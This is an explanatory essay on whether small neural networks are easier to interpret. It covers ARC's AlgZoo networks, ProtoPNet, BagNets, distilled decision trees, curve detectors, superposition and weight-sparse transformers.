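Smaller networks aren't necessarily more readable. David Bau and colleagues (2017) measured how closely the filters in several ImageNet networks correspond to concepts that people have names for. ResNet scored highest, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which has about half as many parameters as VGG. A very compact network may have to use each weight for several purposes, which would make it harder to read.

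### Coarser tasks

Much of the detail in ImageNet comes from fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and tasks without them need far smaller models. *Efficient Neural Networks for Tiny Machine Learning* (2023), a review of models for microcontrollers, found that ImageNet required the largest models of the tasks it covered. None of the ImageNet models fitted the least powerful class of chip, while models for a simple image dataset met a limit of 8 kilobytes with some loss of accuracy. *Tiny Machine Learning* describes networks that decide whether a photograph contains a person. They are more than 90% accurate and use less than 32 kilobytes of working memory, not counting the stored weights.

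Automatic searches have found even smaller networks, with 480 parameters for MNIST and 11,400 for 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. All 11,400 numbers would fit on a few dozen printed pages, so length is hardly an obstacle.

Lillicrap and Kording accept that people can build good compact models where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. They also expect a system that does many things to be less compressible than a specialised one. Tasks with fewer, broader classes therefore limit the scope of their argument, but don't refute it for a thousand classes. Broader classes also don't make the photographs simpler, because a network that only separates animals from vehicles still has to cope with every pose and background.

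### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. She used the Rashomon set to challenge the common assumption that this would reduce accuracy. The set consists of all the models whose accuracy on a task is close to the best possible. If it is large, it probably contains some simple models, and one of them may be readable.

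There is good evidence that such sets are large and varied. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers and other models several times each, from different random starts. The copies of each model had almost identical test accuracy but behaved very differently in stress tests, for example on unusual inputs. This shows that one can often improve some other property of a model without losing accuracy, though not that one can make the model readable enough for people to follow its whole computation, which is a much larger change.

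The best examples of accurate, readable models use tables of data. In a 2018 contest on credit risk, a simple two-layer additive model was about as accurate as its black-box competitors. Researchers also fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and noticed that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to prioritize patients would have put those with asthma at risk. Unlike age or blood pressure, a single pixel means nothing by itself, so restricting an image classifier to a few pixels would make it shorter but no easier to understand.

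For images, the leading example is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues presented in 2018. During training, the network picks out parts of the training photographs as prototypes for each class, such as the head of a particular bird. It then classifies a new photograph by how closely its parts resemble the prototypes, and can show the user the matching pairs. On a set of 200 bird species, it reached 80% accuracy, while the best model of any kind at the time reached 89%. The best accuracy later rose to 92%.

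By these figures, ProtoPNet made almost twice as many errors as the best model of its time. The two models also differ in other ways, so the prototypes may not have caused all the extra errors. A fair test would compare ProtoPNet with the same network without prototypes.

The larger problem is that the user can't see why ProtoPNet judged two patches similar. It shows which patches it matched, but an ordinary convolutional network decides what counts as similar, and its weights are as unreadable as any other network's. The user might assume that the network matched the shape of a beak when it actually matched the colour behind it. ProtoPNet is therefore inspectable if examples count as an explanation, but not if people have to be able to follow the computation from the pixels to the answer. It also isn't compact, and its 200 bird species are far fewer than ImageNet's thousand classes. Its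 results support Rudin's claim that designers can build some readability into a vision model with a moderate loss of accuracy, but they don't answer Lillicrap and Kording, who were asking about the whole model.

A study of genetic sequences by Zijun Zhang (2019) suggests that the loss of accuracy from making networks more interpretable may begin suddenly. Zhang's program rewarded networks both for accuracy and for weights that agreed with what biologists knew. Over a wide range of settings, the networks became much more interpretable with no loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell when the second reward outweighed the first. Biologists could say in advance what a readable weight should look like, but nobody has a comparable list for the inner layers of a photograph classifier.

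### Studying the recipe instead

The architecture and learning rule that Lillicrap and Kording offer as an alternative fit on a few pages, but they don't determine a trained network without the training data. ImageNet's training photographs, shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels and stored at one byte per colour value, take up 193 gigabytes, more than half a million times the size of the 4-bit EtinyNet. The architecture, learning rule and data together are therefore a far longer description of one particular trained network than its weights are.

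The same problem comes up in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review that discusses the proposal to describe networks by their architecture, objective and learning algorithm. The review describes the dataset as "undeniably non-compact" and raises the question of whether every account of vision must include all of ImageNet. It also gives a more hopeful view of trained networks. Only certain sets of weights perform well, so they may share essential properties, and a list of these could be much shorter than the weights themselves.

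Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can communicate the data in a useful way. Even someone who looked at every picture and label would not understand them as a whole. They want the recipe to explain how networks come about, so that people can build new ones and predict what a change will do. The recipe does explain this, but it doesn't explain why a particular network classified a sidewinder as a horned viper. People want inspectable models because they have questions like that.

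Their comparison with biology has a similar gap. They estimate that human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits of information, and take this as a sign that the rules for building a brain are simpler than what the brain learns. That limit is 750 megabytes, about 2,000 times the size of the 4-bit EtinyNet. They point out that most of the DNA is redundant or unrelated to the brain, so the true figure may be far lower, but the limit alone doesn't show that the rules are compact.

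Lillicrap and Kording continued to argue for this approach later in 2019 in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, which they wrote with many others. The paper proposed that neuroscientists describe the brain by its objectives, learning rules and architectures.

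## How small a network people have managed to explain

Researchers have explained very few trained networks all the way from input to answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit working on the theory of AI safety, believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but none larger. That network reads three numbers and picks the second largest. ARC tried and failed to explain a network with 432 parameters, slightly fewer than the 480-parameter digit classifier has. Under looser standards, people have explained parts of image classifiers with millions of parameters.

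### Finding the second-largest number

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. None of them is an image classifier, but they are relevant here because they are about as small as the smallest digit networks and each task has an exact definition.

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of hidden values h:

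new h = ReLU(A × h + b × x)

Here x is the latest number, A and b are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a third table of weights turns the hidden values into one score per position, and the network picks the position with the highest score. A network with d hidden neurons and a list of n numbers has d + d² + n × d parameters. ARC also wrote the weights of some networks by hand, using what it had learned from the trained ones.

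| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding | Accuracy of hand-written version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Full | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial | 99% |

In the smallest hand-written network, the first neuron ends up with the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't. The other neuron ends up with the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, or zero. For the list 3, 5, the hidden values after the 3 are 3 and 0. After the 5, the first neuron computes −3 + 5 = 2 and the other computes 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the other, or 2, and the score for the second position is −2. The network therefore picks the first position, where the 3 is.

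### An explanation has to predict the accuracy

The trained networks have less tidy weights, so ARC needed a test of whether it had explained them. ARC treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss or, in these examples, its accuracy, meaning an estimate derived from the weights by reasoning. Running the network on many lists and counting the mistakes also gives an estimate but doesn't explain why the network works.

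For the 10-parameter network, ARC's derivation starts from the fact that each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. If we plot every possible pair of numbers as a point in a plane, the plane divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the network's two scores is

a₀ × first number − a₁ × second number

with fixed positive values of a₀ and a₁. Four wedges lie away from the line where the two numbers are equal, and there it is enough to check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two wedges contain the line. A perfect network would have a₀ = a₁ there, and the trained one comes within about 1 part in 2,048. Its boundary is therefore slightly tilted, and it makes mistakes only in the thin slivers between this boundary and the true line. The slivers cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions in the plane, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured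 error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to be this precise.

ARC judges such estimates by comparing their squared error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computing. It also uses surprise accounting, which adds up the bits of coincidence that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. In the 10-parameter network, checking the signs of all the weights and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in four wedges adds 4 bits, and finding them nearly equal in the other two adds 11 bits for each, for a total of 40.

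ARC counts this as full understanding if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. Nobody can measure that number exactly, but ARC finds 40 bits plausible. Like Lillicrap and Kording, ARC makes compactness part of the definition of understanding, but it allows a longer explanation for a network that took more optimisation to find.

With 32 parameters, checking every region one by one already adds too much surprise. ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one check cover several similar regions. The two resulting estimates use different symmetries and different amounts of computing, and roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding. For much deeper networks, the number of regions grows exponentially, so checking them all would take far more bits than the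 weights do.

### Five neurons out of sixteen

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for groups of neurons that receive little input from the rest. Neurons 2 and 4 form such a group. Neuron 2 holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds any amount by which the latest number exceeds it, so their sum is the largest number so far. The table shows their values at each step through the list 2, 5, 3.

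| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 7 uses this sum to compute how far the latest number falls below the maximum. After the final 3 in the list 2, 5, 3, that gap is 2. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same calculation with a maximum that leaves out one recent number. Such "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because the smallest of them is the second-largest number. Leaving out the 2 or the 3 gives a maximum of 5, while leaving out the 5 gives 3.

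ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. It has 22 hidden neurons, or 726 parameters by the formula above. The trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the hand-built one. ARC had worked out only five of the 16, and most of the other eleven have dense connections. Its descriptions of those five are also approximate, and it did not work out how much the errors affect the answer. It therefore has no adequate estimate of the 95.3% accuracy.

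ARC challenged other researchers to produce a mechanistic method that estimates the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. Testing the network on 10,000 random lists would typically measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and a mechanistic method would have to match that without using more computing. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the method's error over many altered networks. ARC had already made matching sampling its main research goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025), as a more concrete target than its earlier ones.

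### Two readers' attempts

Two readers of *AlgZoo* posted partial explanations in the comments. The first found that four neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in these neurons, though closer to 95% in some subsets of the data. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour and didn't know how the network keeps track of where the second-largest number was.

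The other reader, Martin Keane, simplified the input by setting every number except the two largest to zero. The network then got every list right, and its behaviour was easier to see. Its hidden values move along a spiral as it reads more of the list, so the angle corresponds to a position. Another shift, about a quarter as large, depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second largest. Keane also found that disabling almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy.

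A commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of measuring them. Keane replied with a method that first records which ReLUs are active at each step. Once these are fixed, each later step is an ordinary matrix multiplication, and the steps combine into a single matrix. This matrix differs for every ordered pair of positions, and a list of ten numbers has 90 such pairs.

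This describes in detail how the network handles an easier task, but it doesn't explain why the network is 95.3% accurate. The simplification sets the other eight numbers to zero, and the network then makes no mistakes, so all its errors must involve those numbers.

### Applying ARC's standard to pictures

An undated research overview from ARC describes a method that estimates the average output of some networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Training adds structure that such a method doesn't account for, and ARC says in the overview that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

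A digit classifier would raise another difficulty, because nobody has a formula for how often each possible picture of a 7 occurs. ARC's lists avoid this problem because their numbers come from a known distribution, the standard normal. ARC would accept learning about the inputs from examples, as long as the reasoning about the network itself remained mechanistic, but it has spent very little time on this problem. A 480-parameter classifier might therefore be harder to explain by this standard than the 432-parameter network.

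People have had more success with questions that have a short answer. Stephen Casper trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits labeled by a secret rule, and challenged others to work out the rule by examining the network. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge. Their success shows that people can sometimes recover what an image network has learned. But Casper had chosen a rule that a person could write down, and no one has such a rule for telling a 4 from a 9.

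### Decision trees for digits

Another approach is to train a more readable model to imitate the accurate network, instead of explaining the network itself. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) does this for MNIST. At each node, the tree multiplies the 784 pixel values by a filter of 784 weights, sums the products, adds a bias, and converts the result into a probability of going right. If the tree goes right at the first node with probability 0.9 and then left with probability 0.8, that path has a probability of 0.72. Each path ends in a leaf, which stores a fixed probability for each of the ten digits. The tree takes its answer from the leaf with the most probable path.

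The filters along the path the digit took can be viewed as pictures to see why the tree classified it as an 8. In a tree with four levels, one of the last nodes only has to separate 3s from 8s. Its filter detects ink in the two places where a stroke would close the gaps in a 3. Filters nearer the top separate larger groups of digits and are presumably harder to describe in words.

| Model | MNIST accuracy | Digits wrong, of 10,000 |
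|---|---|---|
| Soft tree with eight levels, trained on labels | 94.45% | 555 |
| Soft tree with eight levels, trained with the teacher | 96.76% | 324 |
| Convolutional teacher | 99.21% | 79 |

Learning from the teacher closes about half the gap, but the tree still makes four times as many errors as the teacher. One reason is that few training pictures reach each node near the bottom. A full tree with eight levels has 128 nodes in its last row, so if the training digits spread evenly, each of these nodes has about 470 digits from which to set its 785 parameters. To keep the digits spread out, Frosst and Hinton penalised nodes that sent nearly everything the same way, but they relaxed this penalty further down the tree.

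The tree's 255 nodes and 256 leaves have about 203,000 parameters, more than 400 times as many as the 480-parameter µNAS network, which is also more accurate. The tree is easier to read because each answer depends on just eight filters and one leaf. Frosst and Hinton could have gained a little accuracy by averaging over all the leaves, but they chose not to because an explanation would then have to include all 255 filters.

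*Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) also trained decision trees to imitate an accurate MNIST network. It limited them to ten levels, on the grounds that deeper trees are extremely hard for people to understand. The trees trained to imitate the network beat those trained without it at every depth.

Neither kind of tree is likely to work well on photographs. A soft tree compares raw pixels with fixed templates, so shifting a dog a few pixels to the left changes the result at every node. Fully connected networks have the same weakness, and a strong teacher did not make up for it in Urban and colleagues' experiments.

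### Ten curve detectors in a network of 7,000 units

The most thorough attempt to explain part of an ImageNet classifier concerns InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which has 6.8 million parameters. *Curve Detectors* studied ten of its neurons, each of which responds to curves at a different orientation. Curves are a good test case because they are only a little more complex than the edges that most networks detect in their first layer, and because a computer can easily draw them.

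*Curve Circuits* (2021) traced how a network's earlier layers produce the responses of its curve detectors. To check the explanation, a researcher wrote a small program that filled in the weights of a new network without using the trained weights. The new network has hundreds of neurons in five layers and builds up from simple filters to curve detectors. Its neurons respond roughly as the trained ones do to artificial curves of many radii and orientations.

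Rebuilding a mechanism from an explanation is a strong test of the explanation, because neurons built from a vague or mistaken one probably wouldn't work. But the replacement handles the colours and textures of real photographs less well than the original. The researchers had therefore understood the main idea but missed some of the detail that makes the original reliable, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect.

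The explanation also covers very little of the network. InceptionV1 has about 7,000 units, and the first study uses about 7,000 words to describe ten of them. At that rate, describing the whole network would take nearly 5 million words. Families of similar neurons could share a description, as the curve detectors do, but many other units may be harder to describe.

### Testing whether people understand single units

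A researcher who looks at a few pictures and decides that a unit detects dog ears may be wrong. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel measured whether such impressions help people predict what a unit does. They showed crowd workers nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs activates it more, a question they would get right half the time by guessing.

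Researchers tested 767 units from nine models, with about 30 people per unit. The models ranged from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Neither more parameters nor more training pictures made the units easier to understand, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Artificial pictures, which a program optimises to activate a unit as strongly as possible, were less helpful than photographs.

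Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two models with photographs from the 99th percentile of activation, which is still near the extreme. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with artificial examples it was little better than guessing. People had apparently recognised what activates a unit most without learning how it responds to more ordinary pictures.

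In 2024, Zimmermann, David Klindt and Brendel replaced the human subjects with an automatic score that predicts their answers fairly well. They applied it to more than 70 million units from 835 vision models and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. This doesn't mean that shrinking a network makes it interpretable, because accuracy is not the same as size, and even the smallest model in the human study has 14,000 times as many parameters as the µNAS digit network.

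### Why a smaller network can be harder to read

A smaller network may be harder to explain. If it has fewer neurons than useful features, it may use each neuron for several features at once. Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) called this superposition and produced it in small artificial networks.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three features, A, B and C. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane of the two neurons' values, with 120 degrees between them:

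| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a feature, the next layer multiplies the neurons' values by that feature's row and adds the results. If only A is present, the test gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A ReLU turns the negative results into zeros, leaving only A. If A and B are both present, their tests each give only 0.5, so the features interfere with each other. When features rarely occur together, this interference reduces accuracy only slightly, and the network needs one fewer neuron. But a person who looks only at neuron 1 can't tell B from C, since its value is −0.5 for both.

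The 432-parameter network may be an example. ARC needed 22 neurons to lay out its algorithm clearly, while the trained network has 16, and Keane found that removing almost any of those 16 did great harm. Pruning could have a similar effect on image classifiers, because it removes spare neurons and leaves the rest with a larger share of the computation.

By this argument, larger networks should have clearer units, since they have room for a separate unit for each feature. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this argument before their experiment and found no such improvement. Larger networks may also learn more features, in which case just as many would share each unit. All nine models in the experiment have more than six million parameters, so it doesn't show what happens in a network with only a few hundred.

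### Large networks built to be read

If adding neurons isn't enough to make a network readable, a designer can restrict how the network uses them. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge did this by modifying ResNet-50 to make networks called BagNets. They replaced most of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so that each feature depends on only a small patch of the picture. A BagNet scores each patch separately for each class and then averages the scores, so people can see exactly how much each patch contributed to the answer.

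A BagNet using patches of 33 × 33 pixels reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, it did about as well as AlexNet. Patches showing human fingers were among the strongest evidence for a tench, a large fish, because many of the training photographs show anglers holding their catch.

Using a BagNet nearly doubles the number of top-5 errors, and the model shows only where in the image the evidence is. As with ProtoPNet, an ordinary deep network still scores each patch.

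Other designers have limited the number of connections, as Eric Wong, Shibani Santurkar and Aleksander Mądry (2021) did in the classification head of an ImageNet ResNet-50. An ordinary head uses all 2,048 features for every class, but they found that using about 20 per class kept accuracy within a few points. A person can read 20 weights, but this doesn't explain the features themselves.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI extended sparsity to every layer. Their networks are language models trained on computer code, not image classifiers. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. For each of several simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it.

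The parts of Gao and colleagues' sparse networks that performed each task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks with similar overall performance. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one sparse network, one neuron detects quotation marks and another records whether they are single or double. A later layer copies this information to the end of the text. The researchers could follow these steps from start to finish, which is much more than a BagNet allows, though only for one narrow task at a time.

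For a network of a given size, removing more weights made these parts easier to understand but lowered its overall performance. Making the network larger while keeping it sparse improved this trade-off. But sparse networks take roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers had not managed to keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.
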